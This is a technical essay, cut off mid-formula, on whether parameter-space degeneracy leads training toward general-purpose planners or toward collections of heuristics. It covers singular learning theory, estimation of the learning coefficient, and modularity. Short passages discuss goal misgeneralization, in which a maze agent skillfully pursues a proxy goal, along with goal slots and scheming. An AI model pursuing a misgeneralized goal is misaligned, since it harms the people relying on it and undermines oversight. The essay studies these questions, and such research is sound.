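# Whether parameter-space degeneracy favors general-purpose optimizers or collections of specialized heuristics

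## What are the two kinds of solution, and why would the geometry of parameters choose between them?

Parameter-space degeneracy means that many different settings of a neural network's parameters (its internal numbers) produce the same behavior. Some behaviors come from far more settings than others, and several researchers think that training is more likely to find those behaviors. If so, the geometry of parameter space could influence whether a network learns a general method that accepts a goal and works out how to reach it, or a large collection of narrow rules that together accomplish the task. Degeneracy figures in arguments for both outcomes.

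### Parameters and the functions they produce

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a choice of move, through layers of simple arithmetic. Its parameters are the weights, which multiply signals, and the biases, which shift them. A network with a million parameters has a million-dimensional parameter space, in which each point is one complete setting of the weights and biases and determines one function from inputs to outputs. Training usually starts at a random point and takes small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training data. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, takes each step in the direction that would lower the loss fastest on a sample of the data.

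In AXRP's 2024 interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, defines degeneracy as the failure of the map from parameters to functions to be one-to-one, meaning that different parameters can yield the same function. In practice, one can change the parameters along certain directions, known as free directions, without changing the loss or the behavior.

A ReLU unit passes a positive signal through and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose such a unit multiplies its input by 3, subtracts 1, and sends the result on with a weight of 4. For an input of 2, it contributes 4 × 5 = 20. If the incoming weight and bias are doubled to 6 and −2, and the outgoing weight is halved to 2, the unit contributes 2 × 10 = 20, and its contribution is also unchanged for every other input. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives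 the general rule that any positive factor works in place of 2, and each hidden unit can have its own.

This degeneracy gives no reason to expect one solution over another because, as Lau and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, the rescaling is available everywhere in parameter space. Degeneracy that some solutions have and others lack could make a difference. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) lists several sources of it, including redundancy among the signals in a layer. If two units carry the same signal on all the training data, the next layer can take more from one and less from the other, in any proportion, without changing the output on that data. A solution in which every unit carries something different lacks this freedom.

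Around any solution there is a region of parameter space in which the loss stays below a chosen tolerance. That region is the solution's basin, and its size is the basin volume. (Usage varies. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call roughly this region a neighborhood, and keep "basin" for the whole area from which training flows down into it.)

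### Two ways to get around a maze

An agent might have to reach many places in a maze, such as the fountain, the north gate and the storeroom. One network that can do this contains a route planner, which takes a destination and uses the connections between corridors to compute a path. No part of the planner is specific to any one destination.

Another network contains rules such as "turn left at the red wall" or "keep right where the corridor forks". Each rule is a heuristic, meaning a shallow learned rule that works on part of the task and does not take a goal as input. Different errands trigger different rules. The two networks may make the same moves on every errand in training, in which case the training loss does not distinguish them. The inductive bias of training is whatever makes it settle on one network rather than the other. On an errand to a new place, the planner can still find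 a path, but the rules may not cover it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of an optimizer. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective, and if it explicitly represents that objective. The definition depends on the system's internal structure, so reliably achieving a result is not enough. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search; the person who designed it did the optimizing. Similarly, an agent that always reaches the fountain may not be an optimizer, and we would have to examine its internals to find out.

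In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth defined general-purpose search more broadly, by its inputs and outputs. The process takes in a problem or goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that does well on it. It need not list candidate plans and throw out the bad ones. Standard route-finding programs, for example, break a long journey into shorter ones and use straight-line distance to decide which to examine first. Wentworth's main concern is that the process is retargetable, meaning that it can plan for a different goal when given one.

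Each definition covers programs that the other excludes. A program that can search for the shortest way to the cheese, and for nothing else, is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition but not a general-purpose one by Wentworth's. Conversely, Oliver Sourbut objected in a comment on Wentworth's post that the wording seems to include the matrix formula for least-squares fitting, which returns the best answer to any problem of its type without comparing alternatives.

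The argument from degeneracy relies on Wentworth's sense of a general-purpose optimizer: a learned procedure that takes in any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan or output that scores well on that goal. Reusing the procedure across goals is supposed to save parameters. Worries about what an AI system would do with a wrong goal rely more on the 2019 definition, in which the objective is explicitly represented.

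Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes a common picture in which a system divides into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine". A goal slot is a separable part of the network that holds the objective, so changing its content would redirect the rest of the system. In the route planner, it is where the destination is stored. The destination might be supplied with each errand, or training might have fixed it in the weights. It is uncertain whether trained networks have goal slots, and Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that they generally will not.

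### The volume argument

Wentworth's post also contains, in a single sentence, an argument that connects all this to geometry. It has three steps.

1. A solution that fixes fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary.
2. More free parameters mean that the solution takes up more volume in parameter space.
3. A learner that samples good solutions in proportion to their volume finds that solution more often.

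A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose every parameter ranges over an interval of length 1, and each parameter a solution depends on has to stay inside a window of length 0.01. A solution that depends on 100 parameters then fills a fraction 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, of the space. One that depends on 90 fills 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is 10²⁰ times larger.

In real networks the exponents are enormous. Scherlis and Belrose estimated that a random draw from the starting distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, would have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained network. A one percent difference in that exponent changes the probability by 3.6 million orders of magnitude, so if training responds to volume, modest differences in how many parameters a solution constrains could greatly affect which solution training finds.

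The three steps favor whichever solution fixes fewer parameters, but we need a further premise to decide whether that is the planner or the rules. Wentworth assumes that a planner is compact because it uses the same machinery for every destination. Someone who thinks that a handful of shallow rules fixes fewer parameters than a working planner can use the same steps to reach the opposite conclusion.

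The steps are not equally secure. It is almost a matter of arithmetic that fixing fewer parameters leaves more of them free, but people dispute how much freedom trained networks have. Commenting on Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov asked why, if most parameters were free, nobody could compress a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its parameters. Vendrov estimated the practical limit at about a factor of two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the directions free would already make for a very large basin. Bushnaq also doubted that free directions always line up with individual parameters, which they would have to do for the spare parameters to be deleted. The reply seems right to me about the geometry, but how much freedom large models have still needs to be measured.

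The link between free parameters and volume holds when the loss rises quadratically in every direction that is not free. Bushnaq and colleagues describe cases where the loss does not rise this way. In those cases, the learning coefficient from singular learning theory has to replace the number of free parameters.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether training samples solutions by volume at all. An ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and updates it on the data, favors solutions with more volume. But Murfet says in the AXRP interview that no rigorous argument yet extends this to gradient descent. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample as a Bayesian would, though they find reasonable the weaker claim that volume governs the choice between separate basins but not what happens inside one. Vendrov's comment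 instead proposes that training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, finds solutions with small weights regardless of their volume.

Experiments have given conflicting results. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the amount of data explains the conflict. In small image classifiers with up to 600 training examples, they found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. This supports the volume argument where data is plentiful, but the experiments measured accuracy on new images, and a classifier can be accurate whether or not it contains anything like a planner.

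### Why the answer matters

The two kinds of solution should fail differently when circumstances change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese in the top right corner. When they then put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still navigated the maze skillfully but went to the corner. It had learned a proxy goal, reaching the corner, which matched the intended goal on the training data but differed from it elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier described a similar hypothetical case, in which every door in the training mazes is red and the agent learns to seek red things.

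Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. They consider the competent failure potentially more dangerous, since an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes only accidents. A network with a goal slot is the likelier to fail competently, because if the slot holds the wrong goal, the whole planner works toward it, even in mazes it has never encountered. A collection of rules would more likely fail one rule at a time. If someone repaints the red wall, the rule about the red wall stops firing, but the others keep working.

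However, a set of rules that all favor moving up and to the right would also take the mouse to the corner, so competent pursuit of a wrong goal does not prove that an agent has a planner or a goal slot.

### Mixtures

Most real systems probably fall somewhere between the planner and the stock of rules. Carlsmith describes a spectrum and suspects that humans are in the middle of it. People can reason through an unfamiliar task, but they also reach for the cookie jar without deciding to. Carlsmith expects varied environments to favor explicit reasoning and narrow ones to favor local rules. For example, a bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons out every trade, but lose that advantage when both move to a different market.

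A single decision can also combine search and heuristics. The route-finding programs that Wentworth describes use straight-line distance as a rule of thumb inside a search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to search and relies on instincts that years of searching helped to form.

The cheese-seeking mouse is also a mixture. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The mouse headed for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others, depending partly on how near the cheese was. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese's position. By changing one of that layer's 32,768 numbers, the researchers could often send the mouse toward a spot of their choosing, much as one would by rewriting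 a goal slot. But the edit did not work for every spot, and even editing all eleven channels steered the mouse less well than moving the real cheese, which suggests that the network also tracked the cheese in places the researchers had not found.

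## How is degeneracy measured, and is counting free parameters enough?

The volume argument depends on how many parameters a solution leaves free. Counting them works in simple cases, but two parameters may each be free to move alone but not together. A parameter can also be so nearly free that it matters only when we require a very low loss. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many parameter settings give the same function, replaces the count with a measure of how fast a basin shrinks as the loss tolerance gets stricter.

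### How fast a basin shrinks

Let V(ε) be the volume of the region in which the loss is less than ε above its minimum. The learning coefficient λ is the limit of

ε · d(log V)/dε

as ε goes to zero. This is the slope of log V plotted against log ε, at the end of the graph where the tolerance is tiny. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, making the tolerance a hundred times stricter divides the volume by 100^λ. The volume falls by a factor of 10 when λ is 1/2, and by a factor of 100 million when λ is 4. A lower λ therefore means more degeneracy.

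The loss in this definition is an average over all the data that could arise, and a finite training set only approximates that average. A loss landscape can also contain many separate solutions, so Lau and colleagues measured the volume only near one of them. The result is the local learning coefficient, the version we need for comparing a planner with a set of rules.

In the AXRP interview, Murfet gives an example with ten parameters where the loss is the sum of the squares of eight of them. The loss stays below ε only if each of those eight is within about √ε of zero, while the other two can take any value. The volume of this region is proportional to (√ε)⁸, or ε⁴, so λ is 4. With N parameters of which N_free are free, the same reasoning gives λ = (N − N_free)/2. The effective parameter count is 2λ, which in Murfet's example is 8, the number of parameters that affect the loss.

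Steepness does not affect λ. If the loss is 100w² instead of w², the window for w is ten times narrower at every tolerance ε, but as ε falls, the window shrinks at the same rate. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that curvature affects the volume near a quadratic minimum only through a constant that multiplies the power of ε. That constant drops out of the limit, though it can matter a great deal at tolerances that are not tiny.

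Counting free parameters also works in some real networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. It derives λ = K(d + p − 1)/2 for a typical solution in a network that is not too wide, where K is the number of hidden units, d the number of inputs and p the number of outputs. Each unit has d + p weights, and 1 is subtracted because scaling up a unit's incoming weights can be offset by scaling down its outgoing weights. Special solutions that use fewer units have a lower λ.

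### Where the count goes wrong

Suppose a unit has an incoming weight w₁ and an outgoing weight w₂, and the loss is lowest when the unit contributes nothing to the output. Setting either weight to zero achieves this. If the unit passes its input through unchanged, the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂².

At the origin, where both weights are zero, we can change either weight alone without changing the loss. There are two free directions, so the formula gives λ = (2 − 2)/2 = 0, which would mean that neither weight affects the loss. But if we set both weights to t, the loss rises to t⁴. The loss is zero only on the two axes.

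We can find λ from the area. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε when the product w₁w₂ is smaller in size than √ε. That region has area

V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

with natural logarithms here and throughout. As ε shrinks, V scales as ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε). The logarithm changes too slowly to affect the limit, so λ is 1/2 and the effective parameter count is 1, not 0. This makes sense, since to stay near the cross at least one of the two weights has to be near zero.

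At practical tolerances, however, the logarithm makes a difference. When ε is 0.0001, the cross has an area of about 0.22, while a loss of w₁² alone, which also has λ = 1/2, gives a strip of area 0.04. The slope at that tolerance is about 0.41, well below its limit of 1/2. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculated about 0.43 for the same loss at a comparable scale, using a smooth cutoff instead of a sharp one. Singular learning theory accounts for the logarithm with a second number, the multiplicity, which is 2 at the center of the cross and 1 in the quadratic case.

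Counting free parameters can also give the wrong answer for a single parameter. The loss w⁴ has no curvature at zero, so a test based only on curvature counts w as free. But w must stay within ε^(1/4) of zero to keep the loss below ε, which gives λ = 1/4 and an effective parameter count of one half. In general, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, counting the directions with curvature gives only a lower bound on λ.

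### The answer depends on the tolerance

Bushnaq and colleagues also consider the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is a small positive number. The two terms are equal when w = c, and each is then c⁴, so the behavior changes near ε = c⁴. (Their paper prints the crossover as c^(1/4), which appears to be a slip.)

At tolerances well above c⁴, the quartic term dominates, so the region is roughly the interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) and the slope is 1/4. Well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, the interval has length 2√ε/c, and the slope is 1/2. With c = 0.01, the crossover is near 10⁻⁸. A learner that cannot detect loss differences smaller than 10⁻⁶ could not distinguish this loss from w⁴.

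Under the strict definition, λ is 1/2 however small c is, because the tolerance ε shrinks toward zero and eventually falls below c⁴. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore drop the limit and define λ(ε) as the slope at a chosen tolerance. They consider the choice of tolerance an open problem and suggest that it should depend on the question. For example, if networks trained on the same task from different random starts differ slightly in loss, the size of those differences might be a reasonable tolerance.

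### Trading accuracy against degeneracy

So far λ has described a single basin. Singular learning theory uses it to compare basins whose losses differ, by way of the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the loss per example at the bottom of the basin. An ideal Bayesian learner gives each basin probability proportional to e^(−F), so basins with lower free energy get more. The λ log n term comes from the basin's volume. After n examples, parameter settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum have lost most of their probability, so the tolerance is effectively 1/n. The volume at that tolerance is about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

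Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 50, while solution B has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 200. B is more accurate, but A is much more degenerate.

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 661 | 1,942 |
| 180,000 | 4,205 | 4,220 |
| 200,000 | 4,610 | 4,441 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,691 | 12,763 |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 150 log n, near n = 180,000. At 180,000 examples, A is still favored by more than three million to one. By 200,000, B is favored by about 10⁷³ to one. The odds depend exponentially on the free energy, so the learner's preference switches abruptly even though the free energy changes smoothly. Murfet said in the 2024 interview that it was still unclear whether such switches matter in very large models, although Murfet's group had found that transformers with about three million parameters develop in distinct stages.

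When a planner and a set of rules fit the data equally well, nL is the same for both, so only λ log n can differ. If either one has a λ that is lower by 5, which means ten fewer effective parameters, a million examples favor it by a factor of 1,000,000⁵, or 10³⁰.

This analysis applies to a Bayesian learner, and whether gradient descent behaves like one is a separate question. Also, n does not represent training time. Cullen and colleagues stress that a network can move between basins late in training while its data stay fixed. In their account, λ ranks the basins, but the optimizer's dynamics determine when the network moves.

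### When equal loss hides different behavior

Two networks can have the same average loss over errands but behave differently. For example, one might reach the fountain and fail at the storeroom, while the other does the reverse. If we can get from one to the other without raising the loss, the volume in the definition of λ includes both, so it overstates how many ways there are to produce either behavior. The problem disappears only at the lowest possible loss, which trained networks usually don't reach.

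To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues define a behavioral loss, which is the average squared difference, over the training inputs, between the trained network's outputs and those of a network with altered parameters. This loss is zero when the parameters are unaltered, so the method also works for a network that has not finished training. Matching every output is stricter than matching the average loss, so the λ of the behavioral loss is at least as high as that of the ordinary loss. Their effective parameter count is twice the behavioral λ at a chosen tolerance.

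The behavioral loss still depends only on the training inputs, so it is zero between a planner and a set of rules that make the same moves on every training errand. The measurement separates them only by their distance in parameter space, because λ covers only the neighborhood of one network. If a path of equally good parameter settings joined the two within that neighborhood, the measurement would again group them together.

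### Do exact singularities matter in large networks?

A singularity here is a minimum where the loss has no curvature in some direction, such as the center of the cross. The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob argues that exact singularities are the wrong thing to measure in large networks.

Singularities are unstable. Almost any small change to a loss function destroys them, as Vaintrob points out in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. For example, adding c²w² to w⁴ raises the limiting λ from 1/4 to 1/2 for any nonzero c, but when c is small, the volume at any ordinary tolerance barely changes. In a real network, such small terms can come from a layer that only approximates the ideal function.

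Vaintrob illustrates the problem by approximating a network's weight matrix with a product of two smaller matrices. The theory gives a clean answer if most of the matrix's independent components have a strength of exactly zero and the rest are clearly above zero, but in real weight matrices the strengths tend to taper. Vaintrob argues that rounding the weak ones down to zero then gives the wrong free energy, and even the wrong rate at which the free energy grows with data.

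The other reason is that the limit may be unreachable in practice even where the singularity is exact. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob considers a network with one input, 128 hidden units and 256 weights that learns to output zero. Its output is a sum of standard polynomials of increasing degree, and the loss is the sum of their squared coefficients. The coefficients shrink so rapidly with degree that, with n examples, only around (log n)² of them are big enough to affect learning. The measured λ can therefore grow only about as fast as (log n)², and Vaintrob's sampling experiment was consistent with this. By this reasoning, the network would need an astronomical amount of data before λ reached its limit.

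Vaintrob wrongly gave that limit as 64. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student who works on singular learning theory, questioned the figure in a comment, and Watanabe raised the same point by email. The exact formula appears in Watanabe's *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026). For 128 hidden units it gives about 5.65, so the network has about 11 effective parameters, compared with 256 weights. (For a single hidden unit the formula gives 1/2, the same as the cross.) The correction weakens the example, because a slowly rising λ reaches 5.65 with much less data than it would need to reach 64.

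Vaintrob accepted the correction but thinks the fundamental problem remains. Gerraty was inclined to agree about this particular network, but replied that in some two-layer linear and ReLU networks λ does not depend on the width. The data needed to reach the limit would then not have to grow with network size.

Watanabe's paper reaches a more favorable conclusion about singularities in wide networks. It compares two ways of training a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, again with zero as the correct output. If only the second layer is trained and the first keeps its random starting weights, λ is 500,000, exactly half the number of trained weights. Training both layers doubles the number of trained weights, but λ is then at most about 13,700, so the effective parameter count is at least 36 times smaller. This is strong evidence that a raw parameter count can mislead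 in a wide network. But the theorem assumes far more examples than hidden units and describes the limit of large n, so it does not answer Vaintrob's question about how much data is enough.

The best reply to Vaintrob is to measure λ(ε) at a tolerance that training can resolve, rather than in the limit. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) gives two reasons for using this scale. Training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and stochastic gradient descent uses small samples of data, whose noise hides small differences in loss. Parameter settings whose losses differ by less than the noise are equivalent for training, even if they give slightly different functions. The post calls them "pseudo-singularities".

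In *Learning zero*, Vaintrob endorses finite-scale estimates of λ as valid measures of degeneracy and objects only to explaining them by singularities. The instability argument seems to me decisive against using the strict limit to measure trained networks, but it doesn't undermine λ(ε).

A drawback of this reply is that the ranking of two solutions can change with the tolerance. Suppose solution A depends on 100 parameters that each contribute c²w² + w⁴ to the loss, with c = 0.01, while solution B depends on 70 ordinary quadratic parameters. At coarse tolerances, A has a λ of 25 and B has 35, so A is more degenerate. At tolerances below 10⁻⁸, A's λ rises to 50 while B's stays at 35, so B is more degenerate.

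Even then A does not lose its lead in volume immediately, because volume depends on the slope at every tolerance passed so far. If the two basins have equal volume at a tolerance of 1, the ratio of A's volume to B's grows by a factor of 10¹⁰ with each tenfold tightening until 10⁻⁸, then shrinks by a factor of 10¹⁵ with each further one. B's volume overtakes A's only near 10⁻¹³. A claim that planners, or rules, have the lower λ must therefore specify a tolerance.

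The constants that drop out of the limit also matter. If one basin is 10 percent wider than another in each of a million directions, its volume is larger by a factor of about 10^41,000, which makes the factor of 10^30 from a difference of 5 in λ negligible.

### How researchers estimate λ

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network, so researchers instead start at the trained parameters and take a random walk nearby. Each step moves down the gradient of the loss, adds random noise, and pulls back toward the starting point. They average the loss along the walk, subtract the loss at the start, and multiply by nβ, where β controls how far uphill the walk tends to go. Each quadratic parameter contributes 1/2 to the result and each free parameter contributes nothing, so the total estimates λ. The method also works for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement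 Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses it with regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, in place of the loss.

Watanabe proved that the estimate is right on average in the limit of large n, if the walk samples the neighborhood correctly. Correct sampling isn't guaranteed for neural networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual convergence proofs rest on assumptions that fail even for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices.

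Deep linear networks do have the advantage that their exact λ can be computed. Hitchcock and Hoogland used them to test five sampling methods, on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. All five could give accurate averages at some step size, but with the plain method, many runs diverged at those step sizes. Methods that adapt the step to each parameter worked over a wider range and were better at ranking networks by λ, which is what a comparison between two kinds of solution requires. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also uses a known λ to narrow down the sampler settings for a deep linear network, before measuring how individual training examples influence that same kind of network.

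Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the plain method underestimated λ at highly degenerate solutions but was accurate at less degenerate ones, while the adaptive methods overestimated λ at the less degenerate ones. Either error exaggerates the gap in λ between more and less degenerate solutions, which is a problem for such comparisons. The tests on less degenerate solutions used networks of only about 10,000 parameters or fewer, because the exact λ becomes too hard to compute for larger networks.

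*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) also compared estimates of λ with known values. For networks that multiply a 100-dimensional input by two matrices, with a narrow layer of width r between them, theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The best fit to the estimates was about 87r − 0.43r², which has the right shape but is roughly 13 percent too low.

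For polynomials of increasing degree, the estimates fell below the expected value of half the degree. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval creates exact degeneracy, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. Near-degeneracy is more likely. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the hundredth power is almost zero, so its coefficient can change enormously with no detectable effect. Lakkapragada also trained on only 500 points with degrees up to about 1,000, and different polynomials of such high degree can agree at all 500 points.

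Estimates made partway through training are even less reliable, because the walk may reach a lower loss than it started with. Cai tracked five small networks as they learned to recognize handwritten digits. After one pass through the data, the standard estimate averaged about −3,161, but a true λ cannot be negative. Using the lowest loss from the end of training as the baseline, instead of the loss at the current point, gave about +4,323 for the same networks.

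Cai's alternative measures how much the loss varies along the walk, so it needs no baseline. Some of that variation is noise, because each measurement uses a different sample of data. After 40 passes, noise accounted for 77.5 percent of the raw figure. With the noise removed, the measure fell during the first part of training and then rose, whereas the uncorrected version kept falling. The size of the rise depended heavily on how tightly Cai held the walk to its starting point. The measure also responds to a slope in the loss where there is no minimum nearby. Cai therefore treats these mid-training figures as a diagnostic at a particular scale, not as values of λ.

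No exact λ is known for ordinary language models, so Hitchcock and Hoogland could test only whether the estimates for a small four-layer transformer were stable from run to run. The adaptive method they recommend was stable and failed visibly when the step size was too large, while the plain method sometimes returned believable but wrong numbers.

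## Do modularity and reuse make a network more degenerate?

To compare the degeneracy of a planner with that of a set of rules, we need to know which internal structures leave parameters free, and Bushnaq and colleagues identify three. They also argue that a modular network, whose parts exchange little information, should have more free directions in parameter space than one whose parts all depend on each other. This argument does not necessarily favor planners. A planner is a module that many parts of a network could reuse, but a collection of unrelated rules can be even more modular than a network built around a planner.

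### Three sources of free directions

One source of degeneracy is linear dependence among activations, the signals that a layer's units send on. Suppose three units carry the signals a, b and c, and c equals a + b on every training input. A unit in the next layer that computes 2a + 3b + 4c could compute 6a + 7b instead and get the same result, so its weights can move in one direction without changing its output on those inputs. Every unit in the next layer has this freedom separately, so each dependence adds one free direction per unit. If two neighboring layers are each 100 units wide, 10,000 weights connect them. If the activations in the first layer span only 60 dimensions, there are 40 dependences, which give 40 × 100 = 4,000 free directions in the space of those 10,000 weights. Moving along a free direction usually changes several weights together.

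Exact dependence is rare in trained networks, but near-dependence has the same effect at a finite tolerance. If the activations vary by only about 0.01 in some direction, changing the weight on that direction by 1 changes the next unit's input by about 0.01 and the squared error by about 10⁻⁴, so that weight is effectively free at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

Changing these weights makes no difference on the training data, but it could matter for a new input that breaks the rule c = a + b. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay helps by pushing weights on unused directions toward zero. The network then does not respond to variation absent from the training data.

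The second source is linear dependence among gradients, which measure how much the network's output changes with the input to each unit. If some combination of a layer's inputs has no effect on the output, the weights feeding that combination have no effect either. Each dependence removes the curvature from one direction for every unit in the earlier layer. Suppose 10 of the 100 dimensions in the example's second layer have no effect on the output. This removes the curvature from 10 × 100 = 1,000 directions, of which 400 are already among the 4,000, so the total is 4,600.

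These directions have no curvature, but the loss can still rise along them through higher-order terms. For example, the cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂² has no curvature at its center, but it rises when both weights move away from zero.

The third source is synchronized neurons, which are ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same training inputs. When they are on, they all pass their inputs through unchanged, so the group acts as a linear map. We can therefore mix the signals entering the group and undo the mixing on the way out. If the mixing uses no negative coefficients, the units still switch on and off together as before.

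A mixing matrix for k units has k² entries, so four synchronized neurons give 16 free directions. Four unsynchronized neurons give only 4, because we can rescale each one but cannot mix them. In a layer of 100 units, full synchronization gives 10,000 free directions, ten synchronized groups of ten give 1,000, and no synchronization gives 100. These counts assume that the signals entering each group are independent. When the signals span fewer dimensions than the group has units, the group gives correspondingly fewer free directions.

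When a layer is fully synchronized, the weight matrices on either side of it act as a single matrix, so the layer adds almost nothing to the effective parameter count. It passes variables along without computing anything new from them. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, can also synchronize. If two heads of size 64 always attend to the same positions, they have 2 × 64² = 8,192 free directions beyond those that every pair of heads has.

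Bushnaq and colleagues derive most of these counts for fully connected networks and don't regard the three sources as a complete list.

### Which computations need independent signals?

The counts for activations and gradients depend on how many independent signals a solution needs. In *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022) found that, for networks trained to perfect loss, basin breadth as measured by curvature depends on how many independent features the network has and how large they are. A feature here is a function from the network's input to the activation of a unit or a combination of units.

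The paper's example is a network that computes Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂cos(x). If the inputs x cover a wide range, the features 1, x and cos(x) are independent and all three parameters matter. If x always lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then cos(x) stays between 0.995 and 1, so it is nearly constant. Raising Θ₀ by 1 and lowering Θ₂ by 1 then changes the output by at most 0.005.

McDougall and colleagues infer that features that depend on different parts of the input tend to stay independent, while features that depend on the same part are more likely to overlap. A network that discards information about its input should therefore have a broader basin. Using ten rules that respond to ten unrelated cues would tend to narrow the basin, since this requires at least ten independent features. But a planner also needs independent features to represent the maze and the destination, so which solution has the broader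 basin depends on which can discard more of the input.

A commenter on the post objected that the example is unusually clean because its output is linear in the parameters, whereas in a real network the features change as the parameters do. Bushnaq replied that the analysis is an approximation for small changes, and called the result a hint about how to define independent features. When another commenter asked about AI systems' values, Bushnaq said the theory was far from supporting concrete claims about what training selects, especially for anything as poorly defined as goals.

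### From free directions to missing connections

If c equals a + b, we can disconnect c from the next layer and adjust that layer's other weights so that the outputs stay the same on the training data. In the larger example, we keep 60 of the 100 units as a basis and disconnect the other 40, which sets 4,000 weights to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues use this method to convert degeneracy into interaction sparsity, where few pairs of variables in neighboring layers affect each other.

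Synchronized neurons require a different step. Consider the 16 weights that connect a group of four such neurons to four units in the previous layer. If this block of weights is invertible, we can multiply by its inverse to describe the group in new coordinates. This turns the block into an identity matrix, so each new variable depends on only one of those four units. The matrix's twelve zeros match the group's twelve mixing directions. The other four of the group's 16 free directions are the usual rescalings, which we used to set the diagonal entries to one.

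Repeating both steps layer by layer produces a graph of the network's interactions. The graph has at least one missing connection for each free direction that comes from dependent activations or from mixing among synchronized neurons. The proof doesn't cover free directions that come from dependent gradients. It also relies on exact dependence, so Bushnaq and colleagues propose a different method for real networks.

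This result connects degeneracy to simple structure, but sparsity alone doesn't make a network modular. Modularity requires groups of variables that interact much more with each other than with variables outside the group. A sparse network's remaining connections might instead be spread evenly across the graph, leaving no natural place to divide it.

### Why separate modules should have more freedom

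Wentworth gave an informal version of the modularity argument in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*. Suppose two modules each compute a lot internally but exchange only a few variables. There should be many ways to change either module's internals without changing what the other receives, so the network should have many free directions.

A commenter replied that the same reasoning applies to a network with one big module, because its internals can also change without changing its outputs. Another commenter added that the argument would have to show that two modules of n/2 parameters together have more freedom than one module of n parameters. At first glance they have less, since the network has to produce particular behavior in two places instead of one.

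Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether the free directions in different modules interfere with each other. Suppose two modules each have 50 parameters and 20 free directions. If the modules have separate inputs and outputs and no connections between them, moving along a free direction in one cannot affect the other. The free directions add up to 40, so the effective parameter count is 100 − 40 = 60.

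Suppose the second module reads a variable v from the first and multiplies it by an internal weight. If v is zero on all the training data and the weight is also zero, either one can change alone without affecting the output. If both change, v starts to affect the output, so the two free directions interfere, as they do at the center of the cross.

Bushnaq and colleagues find the free directions that are safe from this interference by adding a penalty to the first module's loss for any change in v on any training input. A direction that does not change v cannot interfere with the second module. If holding v fixed removes 5 of the first module's 20 free directions, the effective parameter count rises from 60 to 65. More shared variables generally mean more constraints, so modules with narrow interfaces should keep more of their free directions.

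### How much does a connection cost?

Weak connections between modules should reduce degeneracy less than strong ones. If the second module reads v through a link of strength w, a change in v changes the loss by an amount proportional to w². To keep the loss below ε, the squared change in v must stay below about ε/w², so v can vary more when the link is weak.

Bushnaq and colleagues use this to estimate how many free directions a link removes:

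γ = (1 − 2 log w / log ε) γ̃

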